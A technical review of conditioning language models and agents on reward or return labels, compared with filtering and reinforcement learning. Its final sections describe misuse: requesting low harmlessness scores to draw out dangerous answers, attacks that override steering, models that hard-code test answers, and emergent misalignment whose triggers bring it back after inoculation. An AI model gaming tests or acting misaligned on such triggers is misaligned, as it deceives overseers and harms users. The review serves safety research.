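| Return | Model's prediction | Factor relative to a return of 10 | Chance of becoming the target |
|---|---|---|---|
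| 10 | 70% | 1 | 27.8% |
| 30 | 29% | 5.3 | 61.0% |
| 50 | 1% | 28 | 11.1% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 1,808 | 0.07% |

The program usually sets a target above the typical return, but seldom sets it at 100, which has a probability near zero here under the model. Kumar and colleagues applied the same exponential factor to the returns in the whole dataset, whereas this method applies it to the returns predicted for the current situation.

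The model averaged 126% of human performance (leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the games), compared with 101% for its training data. It beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games. In several games, its three best episodes scored higher than the best episode in the data. An agent can therefore exceed the rewards in its training data even when the prompt doesn't ask for a higher reward than the data contains. However, Lee and colleagues trained the model only once, and its best episodes are weak evidence of how well it typically plays.

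### High requests in language models

The evidence for language models is weaker. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang and colleagues report a positive correlation between requested and obtained rewards for a model with a single score in its prompt, without giving the correlation's size. They suggest that the model could extrapolate to larger requests. But the correlation could be positive even if a request for 4 produced a score of only 1.5, as long as a request for 2 produced less.

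The highest request in their main experiments was about four standard deviations above average. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one response in 30,000 exceeds that. Their assistant dataset has around 160,000 prompts, so with one response each it would contain about five such examples. For a single reward, then, the highest request is at the edge of the data rather than far beyond it.

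When a user weights two objectives equally, however, the default rule requests the maximum score for both. If the two scores were independent, only one response in a billion would score above 4 on both, and even fewer would if the scores conflict. The model had almost certainly never learned from such a response, yet equal weights still gave good, balanced results. This suggests that its performance levels off when the requested scores go beyond the training data, as the decision transformer's does. The published results are average scores for each set of weights, so they show which trade-offs the model achieved, but not how far it fell short of its targets.

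Because too few responses scored high on both rewards, Yang and colleagues added a second stage of training, on the model's own responses.

### High scores on everything are rare

Suppose a user wants a response in the top fifth for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The share of responses that meet both conditions depends on how the two scores are related.

| Scores | Share of responses in the top fifth for all of them |
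|---|---|
| One score | 20% |
| Two independent scores | 4% |
| Two normally distributed scores with a correlation of −0.5 | about 0.8% |
| Three independent scores | 0.8% |
| Seven independent scores | 0.0013% |

Responses that succeed on two moderately conflicting objectives are as rare as responses that succeed on three unrelated ones. With seven independent attributes, the number in SteerLM's prompts, only about one response in 78,000 would succeed on all of them.

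Precise scores make the data even sparser. Rewards-in-Context rounds each score to one decimal place, so there are 81 possible values between −4 and 4 and 6,561 possible pairs. If 160,000 responses had independent, normally distributed scores, about 250 of them would have the label (0.0, 0.0) and only about five would have (2.0, 2.0). If the two scores had a correlation of −0.5, there would probably be no examples of (2.0, 2.0).

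When a combination has no examples, the training data look the same whether it is rare or impossible, like the very short but maximally helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. If it is only rare, more samples would eventually produce it.

### One scale for every prompt

Even a combination of scores that is common in the dataset may be impossible for a particular prompt. Some Reddit posts have no summary that is both very funny and fully faithful, and a question with a one-word answer leaves little room for a high score on depth. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and 39% of responses to easy prompts are in the top fifth, but only 1% of responses to hard ones. Coverage is then 20% overall, but 1% for hard prompts.

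Video games have the same problem. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, point out that R_high is the highest return across all games, and that for some games the data contain no episode near it. For each game, they replace the exponential factor with the fraction of recorded episodes at a given return that came from expert play. In Amidar, this fraction is highest at middling returns, so always favouring higher targets is wrong there. They also found that the model's predicted returns can differ considerably from the recorded ones, so their method relies less on the predictions when the two disagree. They report better play across a range of Atari games, without retraining the model.

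Ranking responses across all prompts causes another problem, because the label then describes the prompt as well as the response. For example, we might sort four responses into two bands by politeness.

| Prompt | Politeness score | Band over all prompts | Rank within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday greeting | 0.99 | Top | Better |
| Write a birthday greeting | 0.90 | Top | Worse |
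| Reply to this insult | 0.70 | Bottom | Better |
| Reply to this insult | 0.30 | Bottom | Worse |

The bands only separate greetings from replies to insults, which the model can already tell apart from the prompt. They don't distinguish better replies to the insult from worse ones. The training data also has no top-band replies to the insult, so a user who requests that band gets whatever the model has generalised from other prompts. It might write a politer reply, or it might write the kind of text that usually has a top label, such as a cheerful greeting. Quark's tokens can have this fault too, although its pool holds responses to 85,000 prompts and the bands would rarely separate them this cleanly.

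### Do models treat written numbers as quantities?

A model can fill gaps in the data if it learns that 1.9 lies between 1.8 and 2.0. This is almost built into the decision transformer, because its linear layer maps similar returns to similar vectors. A language model receives digits as tokens and has to learn how the numbers they represent are ordered and spaced.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, argue that language models judge quantities too poorly for this to work reliably. They cite earlier research on how models represent numbers but don't test the claim directly. Their method replaces the scores with a single token.

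1. Train ten *utility functions*, small networks that each turn a reward vector into one number. Every function increases with every reward, and training pushes the functions to differ from one another.
2. For each response, compute all ten utilities and find its percentile in the dataset for each.
3. Label the response with the token of the function where its percentile is highest.
4. Train the model to reproduce the response given the prompt and the token.

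At test time, the program turns the user's weights into a target vector and picks the function that gives this vector the highest value. A token represents a kind of trade-off rather than a level of quality. In the paper's example, a response gets the token for the function on which it reached the 68th percentile, because it did worse on the other nine.

In the plotted results, this method reached better Pareto fronts than Rewards-in-Context. Raters also preferred its responses in 46 of 60 comparisons, though all 12 raters judged the same five prompts. To check whether the model follows its tokens, Cheng and colleagues requested the ninth function and measured all ten. The ninth averaged 0.68, and the others averaged between 0.49 and 0.58. This is encouraging, but the test covers one token on one task, and the ninth function might score well under other tokens too.

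These results don't isolate the effect of written numbers, because the new method also changes what the label means. When Cheng and colleagues kept the tokens but used simple weighted sums as the utility functions, the fronts were worse, so the label's content explains at least part of the advantage. A fairer test would give two models the same labels, written as numbers for one model and as tokens for the other.

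Other evidence suggests that models learn something from digits. To produce the rising scores in Rewards-in-Context, a model needs at least a rough sense of the numbers' order. In the pretraining experiments of Fan and colleagues, a two-digit quality score sped up learning but a rounded score didn't, so the model must have used the extra digit. Neither result shows that a model can respond correctly to a number it rarely or never saw in training. Yang and colleagues expect finer scores to help with this, and suggest that SteerLM's whole numbers may limit extrapolation to higher rewards. An experimenter could test whether a model can handle unseen numbers by removing all training examples with scores from 1.5 to 2.0, then requesting 1.7 and measuring the result.

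### What can developers do about poor coverage?

With bands like Quark's, the top label always has examples. With several objectives, this is true of each objective separately, but there may be no example with the top label for all of them. The explanation model of Ramnath and colleagues has 250 possible combinations of tokens (5 × 5 × 5 × 2), and users always request the best one. If the scores were independent, fewer than 1% of the examples would have that combination.

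Ranking responses within each prompt gives every prompt a response with the top label. This method resembles the advantage conditioning of Kumar and colleagues, which worked better than conditioning on the return. It requires several responses to each prompt, as in UltraFeedback, which has four. However, the best response gets the top label even if all the responses are terrible, so the user can no longer use the label to ask for a response that is good by a fixed standard.

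Of these remedies, only new samples can add behaviour that the original data lack. They improved the results of Quark and Rewards-in-Context, and Cheng and colleagues found that each of two rounds helped. But the model has to produce a good response before it can learn from it. If one sample in a million meets the request, a round of 20,000 samples has only a 2% chance of containing one. Several rounds that gradually raise the requested reward are more promising, because each round can make responses at the next level less rare. The developer also has to trust the reward model's scores for texts unlike those it was trained on.

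Requesting a direction instead of a score avoids asking for the impossible, which suits users who want as much as they can get. Someone who needs a particular level, such as a moderately detailed summary, still has to specify a score and hope the training data cover it.

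## Does conditioning beat filtering the data or reinforcement learning?

Two obvious alternatives to conditioning on a high return are filtering, which imitates only the good examples, and reinforcement learning. Conditioning and filtering usually score about the same in published comparisons. Methods that learn the value of single steps, or that keep collecting new samples, can often do better than both, partly because they can combine the good parts of different attempts.

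### Joining parts of different episodes

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a three-state example in which the data contain every move the agent needs, but no request makes it succeed reliably. In a version with the parcel robot, the robot has time for two moves and gets a reward of 1 for a delivery. Some recorded trips start in the lobby and others in the storeroom.

| Recorded trip | Return |
|---|---|
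| Lobby, then away from the junction (half of lobby trips) | 0 |
| Lobby, junction, wrong turn (half of lobby trips) | 0 |
| Storeroom, junction, correct turn (all storeroom trips) | 1 |

At test time, the robot starts in the lobby. It should go to the junction and take the correct turn, but no recorded trip contains both moves. Since no trip from the lobby earned 1, training doesn't determine what the robot will do if the user requests 1. If the user requests 0, the robot goes to the junction half the time. The countdown leaves the request at 0, so the robot takes the wrong turn there.

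Requesting 0 in the lobby and 1 at the junction would give a success rate of 50%, but a user would think of this only if they already knew the answer. It also fails for a decision transformer that conditions on the whole history, because no recorded trip from the lobby took the correct turn.

Value learning solves the problem by working backwards, one step at a time. The value Q of taking action a in state s is

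Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The correct turn at the junction earns 1, so the best value at the junction is 1. Moving there from the lobby earns nothing immediately but leads to a state worth 1, so that move is worth 1 too. The calculation has joined two trips at the state they share, which is *stitching*. A return label can't do this because it depends on what happened after a move, not on the best that could have happened.

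The example works only if the data comes from two sources that behave differently at the junction. If a single policy had made all the trips and chosen its moves only by its current position, some trips from the lobby would have succeeded, and the difficulty would then be low return coverage.

A neural network might still stitch recordings together by generalising, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on a task where a point had to move to a goal. Some recordings led upwards from the start, and others led from the left side to the goal. The simpler network of Emmons and colleagues did almost as well as value learning. The decision transformer failed completely because it kept reproducing the recordings that began at the start.

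The researchers then added recordings that led from the start to the right, and the simpler network failed too. In the easier test, it had apparently just followed the usual behaviour until it reached states where the return label pointed to the goal. (One of the two value-learning methods also struggled with the harder test.)

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, replace the countdown by requesting, at every step, the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state. In the parcel example, they would request 0 in the lobby and 1 at the junction, so a robot that ignores its history would succeed half the time. They prove that, in deterministic environments, this method does at least as well as any request that follows the countdown. They also prove that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the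 data support, which previously required value learning. In their experiments with simulated robots, the method outperformed both the decision transformer and the simpler network.

The method could be risky when outcomes depend on chance. In the earlier bandit with a safe reward of 0.9, the highest recorded return is 1, and requesting it makes the agent gamble.

### What would stitching mean for text?

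Suppose two answers to a maths problem both score 0. One starts with the right equation but makes an arithmetic mistake, while the other starts with the wrong equation but calculates carefully. Combining the first answer's equation with the second's careful calculation would give a correct answer, but both are labelled failures because each label covers a whole answer.

However, a language model's state is all the text so far, so two answers that start with different words never reach the same state. Even value learning can't combine parts of the two by simple counting. The model has to generalise, predicting that the careful working from one answer would also fit after the other's opening.

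Stitching is often unnecessary when one model wrote all the answers. If the model picks the right equation half the time and calculates correctly a fifth of the time, independently of the equation, a tenth of its answers get both right. These answers are already in the data with a high label. Stitching matters more when the data come from different writers, or when a task is so long that complete successes are very rare.

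Labelling each sentence, as Korbak and colleagues did in pretraining, credits the good parts of a failed answer, but the labels can't show which openings make a good ending possible.

### Keep the poor examples or delete them?

If the reward is pass or fail, conditioning and filtering lead to the same ideal policy, as with the good and bad tokens in pretraining. In practice, they differ because data is limited and networks are imperfect.

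Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect conditioning to do better than filtering when the poor episodes show how to act in situations that the good ones rarely cover. A strict filter discards this information and may leave very little data, but a model trained on filtered data has only one behaviour to learn.

Their worst-case bounds reflect this trade-off. Keeping only a tenth of the episodes multiplies the part of filtering's error bound that depends on the amount of data by about 1.8 (the fourth root of 10), while a return coverage of a tenth multiplies the corresponding part of conditioning's bound by 10. Actual errors can be far below these bounds, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better in practice.

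Conditioning does have one clear advantage over filtering: the user can change the request after training, whereas changing the filter means training the model again.

In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) compared conditioning with filtering on the nine D4RL datasets for walking and running robots, with all rewards moved to the last step of each episode. For filtering, they kept the best 10% of episodes and trained an ordinary two-layer network to imitate them. The table gives average scores over five training runs, where 100 is expert performance.

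| Dataset | Filtering, simple network | Decision transformer | Decision transformer, filtered data | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 60.8 | 63.1 | 60.2 | 43.9 |
| Medium-replay | 69.4 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 49.0 |
| Medium-expert | 104.6 | 104.3 | 98.0 | 29.4 |
| All nine datasets | 78.2 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 40.8 |

The filtered network beat the decision transformer on seven of the nine datasets, using about half as many parameters and a third of the training time. But its overall lead is small compared with the variation between runs, and almost all of that lead comes from the medium-replay data.

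The two decision transformer columns better show the effect of poor episodes, because both use the same network. Training on all the data scored 2.5 points higher on average, so the poor episodes seem to have helped a little. On two robot-arm tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, however, the decision transformer succeeded 91% of the time after training only on successes and 86% after training on everything. The simple network trained on filtered data succeeded 89% of the time. In pretraining, too, neither approach was better on every task.

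### Value learning and the timing of rewards

Value learning did badly in Omori and colleagues' tests, but the timing of the rewards was a major reason. In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot on two versions of the same data. One version gave rewards at every step. The other gave a single reward of 1 to the best quarter of episodes and 0 to the rest. The table shows their scores, averaged over four datasets.

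| Rewards | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 97.2 | 105.4 | 110.6 |
| Pass or fail for the episode | 98.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 |

Both value-learning methods beat the decision transformer when they had a reward for every step. When rewards became less frequent, the decision transformer's average hardly changed, while IQL fell from first place to last. Caunhye and Jeewa didn't test filtering, which might have done just as well with pass-or-fail labels.

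The need for stitching also matters. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value learning had an especially large advantage in AntMaze, where the recorded behaviour is very random and the robot has to stitch together parts of different routes.

### How much can one round improve a policy?

Success rates of 49.5% and 50.5% are so similar that one round of conditioning on success raised the average in Russo's bandit by only 0.00005. Russo proves an identity that accounts for this number exactly. In every state, these three quantities are equal:

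- **Relative improvement:** the gain from choosing the next action with the new policy and all later ones with the old policy, divided by the old success rate.
- **Policy change:** the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the new policy π and the old policy π₀, which is Σ π₀(a) · (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)², summed over the actions.
- **Action-influence:** the variance of the actions' success rates under the old policy, divided by the square of their average.

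In the bandit, the two actions' success rates are 0.005 above and below the average of 0.5, so the action-influence is (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001. Conditioning multiplies the actions' probabilities by 1.01 and 0.99, which gives a policy change of 0.0001. The overall success rate rises by 0.00005, and dividing that by the old rate of 0.5 also gives 0.0001.

The four answers about the sky differed much more in their chances of a 5. Their action-influence is about 2.16, so one round multiplied the chance of a 5 by 3.16, from 17.5% to about 55%.

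Further rounds with fresh data help, but improvement can be slow. In the bandit, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. Starting from even odds, the policy would need about 110 rounds to choose the better action 90% of the time.

Russo describes success conditioning as cautious because it makes the largest estimated improvement possible within a limit on the χ² divergence determined by the data. TRPO and PPO also restrict how far a policy can move in one update, but they use a different measure, and the engineer chooses the limit.

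The χ² divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare actions especially heavily. Suppose an excellent response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the old policy. A new policy could raise this to about 1% if its χ² divergence from the old policy were limited to 1, compared with about 16% under the same limit on the KL divergence.

The identity also lets engineers estimate the improvement without new samples or ratings, by comparing the old and new models' probabilities on the successful examples they already have. If the probabilities hardly differ, the success rate has hardly improved. This assumes that the new model has learned the conditioned policy accurately, since the identity doesn't cover training errors.

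Policy gradient methods start out in the same direction as success conditioning, but they can go further, partly because they draw fresh samples after every update and their data keep improving. Generating and scoring new samples can take a lot of resources, though, so it may be worth taking many training steps on the old ones first.

### Goal-conditioned finetuning

*Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared conditioning, filtering and reinforcement learning on the same language model, Qwen3-4B. For the toxicity task, the model wrote a response to each of 85,000 prompts, and Perspective API scored the responses. For the coding task, the researchers used 20,000 existing solutions with scores for how fast they ran.

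The basic version uses five reward tokens, as Quark does, but never collects new responses. An improved version writes the goal in plain language, such as a request for a non-toxicity score greater than 0.80, and treats each response as an example of every threshold it passes. A response that scored 0.95 can therefore demonstrate both "greater than 0.80" and "greater than 0.90". Schmidhuber's "more than" command used the same idea.

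| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Programs that pass the tests | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (best 25%) | 0.139 | 72.3% | 0.563 |
| Reward tokens | 0.134 | 71.8% | 0.650 |
| Written thresholds | 0.115 | 77.7% | 0.714 |
| Quark | 0.107 | 81.3% | 0.730 |
| PPO | 0.102 | 82.6% | 0.719 |

The only large advantage of plain reward tokens over filtering was in efficiency, and it disappeared with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, where filtering scored 0.515 and reward tokens 0.501. Written thresholds beat filtering on both models. On Qwen, they beat every filter Li and colleagues tried, from keeping the best 10% of examples to keeping the best 60%.

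The improved version also does some filtering, because the researchers remove all thresholds below the median score. With five equal bands, only the thresholds at the 60th and 80th percentiles remain, so responses below the 60th percentile drop out of the training data. When the researchers kept all the thresholds, toxicity rose from 0.115 to 0.156, which is worse than ordinary filtering. These results support conditioning among good examples, but not keeping the worst ones.

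The goal labels themselves helped. When Li and colleagues repeated the good examples as often as the threshold method does but left out the labels, toxicity was 0.132 and the efficiency score was 0.598, only slightly better than filtering.

When the goal was a score with two decimal places, 63.0% of programs passed, compared with 73.1% when it was a range of scores. Other methods that write precise scores in the prompt may have the same problem, although a larger dataset might reduce it.

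Quark and PPO, which collect new responses during training, did best overall and were close to each other, as in the original Quark experiments. They also took longer. On the coding task, PPO needed 24.5 hours and Quark 20.8, compared with 12.4 for written thresholds, partly because the system had to run every new program to score it.

### Comments instead of scores

A written comment can contain more information than a score. If a rater writes "correct but hard to follow", converting the comment to a 3 out of 5 loses both the praise and the criticism. A model can learn from the comment directly by training to reproduce the response given the prompt and the comment. After training, the user writes the comment they want the new response to deserve, such as "correct and easy to follow". The earlier work on textual feedback used comments like these as labels.

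Filtering is harder to apply when responses are labelled with comments, because someone first has to decide which comments count as good. Conditioning doesn't need the comments ranked, but it still relies on the model to generalise if no response in the data received the requested comment.

### Conditional training as a first stage

*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses conditional training to prepare an image generator for preference optimisation. Its data are pairs of images, with each image labelled as a win, tie or loss on five measures, including beauty and how well it matches the prompt.

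In the first stage, the model learns to reproduce the preferred image given its label. The second stage is a conditional form of DPO. If one image is more beautiful but the other matches the prompt better, training with the label "win on beauty, lose on matching" makes the more beautiful image more likely relative to the other, and training with the opposite label does the reverse.

With SDXL, a widely used image generator, the model with only the first stage beat the original in 55% to 57% of comparisons, averaged over six automatic measures. The model with both stages won 69% to 73%. On beauty, however, the model with only the first stage lost more often than it won.

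This is a weak test of supervised conditioning, because the first stage was a warm-up that trained only the parts of the network that process the label. The researchers ran a fuller test on an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, where they also trained the main network and gave each method the same amount of data.

| Method | Average win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 66.7% |
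| Full conditional supervised training | 73.2% |
| DPO on pairs without conflicting scores | 78.7% |
| Both stages | 81.1% |

Supervised conditioning did better than ordinary DPO here, but not as well as DPO with the conflicting pairs filtered out. The two-stage method had the highest average, so the conflicting pairs were useful once the labels showed which image was better on each measure.

### Reward tokens inside reinforcement learning

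*RC-GRPO* also starts with conditional training, but then uses the reward tokens to make the samples in reinforcement learning more varied. It builds on GRPO, a method that samples a group of attempts at each task and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two attempts out of five succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the successes get an advantage of about 1.2 and the failures about −0.8. If all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. A model that succeeds on 95% of attempts produces such groups 77% of the time.

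The researchers applied their method to tasks that require several function calls, such as finding a file and moving it to another folder. An attempt earns 1 if it makes all the required calls and leaves the system in the right state, and 0 otherwise. In the first stage, the model learns from 720 correct attempts with a high-reward token in the prompt and 720 failed attempts with a low-reward token. In the second stage, the model is trained with GRPO, and each attempt gets one of the two tokens at random, so a group of attempts is more likely to contain both successes and failures. At test time, the prompt always has the high-reward token.

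The test set has 80 tasks, and all the published overall percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks.

| First stage | Second stage | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts, no tokens | GRPO | 39 (48.75%) | 28 (35.00%) |
| Correct attempts, no tokens | GRPO with tokens | 37 (46.25%) | 28 (35.00%) |
| All attempts, with tokens | GRPO | 59 (73.75%) | 37 (46.25%) |
| All attempts, with tokens | GRPO with tokens | 68 (85.00%) | 39 (48.75%) |

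Using tokens in the second stage didn't help models that hadn't learned them in the first. When the models had learned them, using them in the second stage helped Qwen solve nine more of the 80 tasks and LLaMA two more. LLaMA's gain could easily be chance. Qwen's gain is 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 24 if the results are treated as independent samples.

Comparing the models task by task would be more precise, since they all attempted the same tasks. Qwen's gain would be significant at the usual 5% level if ordinary GRPO solved no more than four tasks that the full method failed. But the paper reports only totals, with no repeated training runs to show how much the results vary. It also lists a larger batch size for the full method (256 instead of 64), which may have helped.

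The choice of first stage made a bigger difference. With ordinary GRPO afterwards, Qwen solved 20 more tasks if it had first learned from both good and bad attempts with tokens. The gap is too large to plausibly come from the choice of test tasks. However, the first stage with tokens used twice as many examples and went through them five times instead of twice, so the tokens may not explain all of the gain.

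The test tasks may also be too similar to the training tasks. The benchmark has four versions of each question, and the researchers say they kept all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set. The test set should therefore have equal numbers of each version, but it has 18, 17, 22 and 23. Some test questions may have close variants in the training data, which would raise the scores of all the trained models.

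The paper's explanation for the method is incomplete as well. It proves that if the two tokens lead to different success rates, the rewards within a group must vary. But the model doesn't always learn from varied rewards. Suppose the high-reward token always led to success and the low-reward token always to failure. The advantages would often be far from zero, but the updates would average to zero, because no action did better than another under the same token. For the model to improve, some attempts with the same token must succeed and others fail.

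## What are the risks of a model that still knows how to give low-reward answers?

If a game-playing agent can reach a low, medium or high return on request, a player could set it to a beginner's level. A chatbot trained in the same way on harmlessness scores can also write harmful responses, and anyone who controls the score in the prompt can request them by setting a low score.

Yang and colleagues warn in the impact statement of *Rewards-in-Context* that malicious users could put harmful target scores in the prompt. They add that all conditional training methods have this problem.

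By the Bayes formula, requesting a low reward score can make a model much more likely to give dangerous answers. Suppose the model that wrote the training data refused a request for dangerous instructions 98% of the time and complied 2% of the time, and only the compliant answers got the lowest harmlessness score. If a user requests that score, a perfectly trained model will comply every time, which is 50 times as often as in the data. With a reward vector, the user can also request the highest helpfulness score, which favours the most useful of the dangerous answers.

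### Keeping the label out of the user's reach

Yang and colleagues suggest only extra checks and filters as a remedy. A provider could also fix the harmlessness score and let users adjust only safer qualities, such as humour. But the scores in Rewards-in-Context are ordinary text, so a user could type a second set into the message, and the provider would have to detect and remove it. Reward tokens like Quark's are easier to protect, because the provider can prevent typed text from being converted into them. None of these protections work if the developer publishes the model's parameters, since anyone running the model can then write the whole prompt.

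The provider also has to choose the fixed score, and the maximum isn't always best. For example, some of the evasive replies from Rewards-in-Context came from putting full weight on harmlessness.

The results of *Quark* and *Safety Pretraining* suggest that training on bad examples, instead of deleting them beforehand, can keep a model's writing varied and even make the model safer. According to Yang and colleagues, negative responses also help the model learn what the scores mean. The worst examples can still do more harm than good, as in the goal-conditioned finetuning of Li, Dong and colleagues, so a developer may want to keep only some of the bad examples.

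### Can the surrounding text override the label?

Even if users can't change the label, they write much of the text around it. Castillo and colleagues explain why this matters with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model has to infer the source f from the text so far:

p(next word | text) = Σ_f p(next word | text, f) · p(f | text)

Suppose the next word is an insult with probability 20% on Reddit and 0.1% on Wikipedia. If the text so far has a 95% chance of coming from Wikipedia and a 5% chance of coming from Reddit, the chance of an insult is about 1.1%. If a user then adds a few Reddit-style sentences that lower the probability of Wikipedia to 10%, the chance of an insult rises to about 18%. Whoever writes the context therefore controls the second factor in the formula, the probability of each source.

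A model that receives the source as an input doesn't have to infer it, so with the Wikipedia label, the chance in this example stays at 0.1%. The text can still affect the first factor, and if the label is just another part of the prompt, later text can contradict it.

### A separate control channel

Castillo and colleagues therefore gave their model, Mancelle-3B, two separate inputs. An encoder processes the control signals, and a decoder processes the conversation and writes the reply. The decoder attends to the encoder's output but not vice versa, so no information flows from the text to the encoder.

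The signals come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into many features, each ideally with a recognisable meaning. The researchers started with 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3 4B. They removed those that were unclear, very rare or very common, grouped similar features from the rest, and kept the 844 groups, called units, that best covered the training text. For each stretch of about 256 tokens, the encoder receives up to 48 units that are active in the text and up to 48 that aren't.

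To make the model rely on these signals, the researchers cut the training documents at 15% of the boundaries between stretches and joined pieces of different documents. After a join, the earlier text doesn't help the model much in predicting what comes next, but the control signals still describe the text that follows.

The steering test used 100 concepts, such as rental services or loans and mortgages. The model had to answer an unrelated question while working the concept into its reply, and a language model scored how well the reply conveyed the concept, from 0 to 2. To test robustness, an automated attacker added text to the question to try to remove the concept without spoiling the reply. For each method, the last column covers only those of the 50 tested concepts that the method conveyed well without the attack.

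| Model and method | Concept score | Share of score kept under attack (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, signals from examples | 1.31 | 95% (90 to 100) |
| Mancelle-3B, signals from a description | 1.14 | 97% (92 to 103) |
| Pythia-2.8B, finetuned to follow steering instructions | 1.61 | 69% (61 to 77) |
| Pythia-2.8B, finetuned in the style of SteerLM | 1.13 | 77% (68 to 86) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 1.19 | 23% (16 to 30) |
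| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in the prompt | 1.21 | 29% (23 to 37) |

The fairest comparison with SteerLM is between the second and fourth rows, because both methods start from a one-sentence description and steer about equally strongly. The separate channel clearly kept more of its effect under attack.

The other comparisons are more mixed. Pythia finetuned on instructions steered more strongly than Mancelle before the attack. In a second automated attack, it kept a smaller share of its score than Mancelle (85% against 92%) but still ended with the higher score (1.41 against 1.23). The paper gives no intervals for this second attack. Mancelle led Qwen by 0.11 before the attack, but the interval runs from about 0 to 0.23, so the lead could be due to chance, and Qwen wrote more fluently. An attacker who can change a model's internal activations weakens Mancelle's steering about as much as it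 weakens the ordinary prompting and steering methods.

The experiments don't show how much of the robustness comes from putting the signals in a separate channel. None of the comparison models learned labels during pretraining, so learning the signals early may also have helped. Isolating the channel's effect would require a comparison with a model pretrained with the same signals written into its text.

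The method also has drawbacks. At 400 million parameters, Mancelle scored 0.15 on a combined test of general ability, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary model of similar size and about 0 for random guessing. The researchers estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repeating any during training would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

The main limitation for safety is that the test concepts were topics, and a model that keeps mentioning mortgages under pressure won't necessarily stay harmless. Descriptions of what to avoid steered the model towards the unwanted concept, although reversing the concept's signal worked. The attacks also used the strongest setting, where the requested concept completely determines the signals for the reply. At weaker settings, the model partly predicts its own signals from the conversation, so the user's text could influence them. Castillo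 and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect that exploiting it would require access to the model's parameters.

### Requesting bad behaviour during training

Two recent methods also add descriptions to training prompts and change them when the model is in use.

| Method | Prompt in training | Prompt in use |
|---|---|---|
| Return-conditioned training | States the score that the response earned | Requests a high score |
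| Inoculation prompting | Requests the unwanted behaviour | Leaves the request out |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Describes how the response is judged | Describes a better judge |

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the second method with GPT-4.1, which they finetuned on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. When they left that sentence out at test time, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to use Spanish generally.

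In this example, every training prompt contains the instruction, so the data don't show what the model should do without it. The Bayes formula therefore gives no answer for an ordinary prompt. The method relies on the model's earlier training, which had already taught it to answer English questions in English.

Inoculation has a more serious use against *emergent misalignment*, in which a model finetuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Tan and colleagues found that a single sentence describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced this effect with three datasets. The inoculated models still showed the narrow fault.

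Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model can learn a useful skill from flawed examples without learning the flaw. They finetuned Qwen 2 7B on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the finetuned model hard-coded answers less often and wrote correct programs more often than one trained without the request. With two of the four wordings tested, it also wrote correct programs more often than the original model. The method also reduced toxicity, agreement with users' wrong answers, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

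A small change in wording can make an inoculation prompt much less effective. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer were correct worked well, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well. The researchers suggest choosing prompts that produce a lot of the unwanted behaviour before finetuning. In four of the five cases they tested, the correlation between how much of the behaviour a prompt produced and how well it later worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. Such prompts can be hard to find for a model that refuses harmful requests, which may be why *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour.

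The two 2025 papers describe the link to conditional training differently. Tan and colleagues list conditional pretraining as earlier evidence that adding descriptions to training data can improve a model's behaviour. Wichers and colleagues emphasise that their method needs only a description of the bad behaviour, whereas conditional training needs labels separating good outputs from bad ones.

### The behaviour can come back

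A model trained with inoculation can still produce the unwanted behaviour, much like a return-conditioned model. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to follow requests for that behaviour. One of these, Qwen 2.5, also complied more with other harmful requests. The researchers suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses.

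Blocking the exact training prompt wouldn't be enough. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about writing code, with no mention of malice, could bring back general misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculation often removes bad behaviour under ordinary prompts, but that the behaviour still appears when the prompt contains certain triggers. These can include harmless instructions and even ones that mean the opposite of the training prompt. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to its state under the training prompt. Similarity between these states predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts, so a filter that looks only for similar wording could miss effective triggers.

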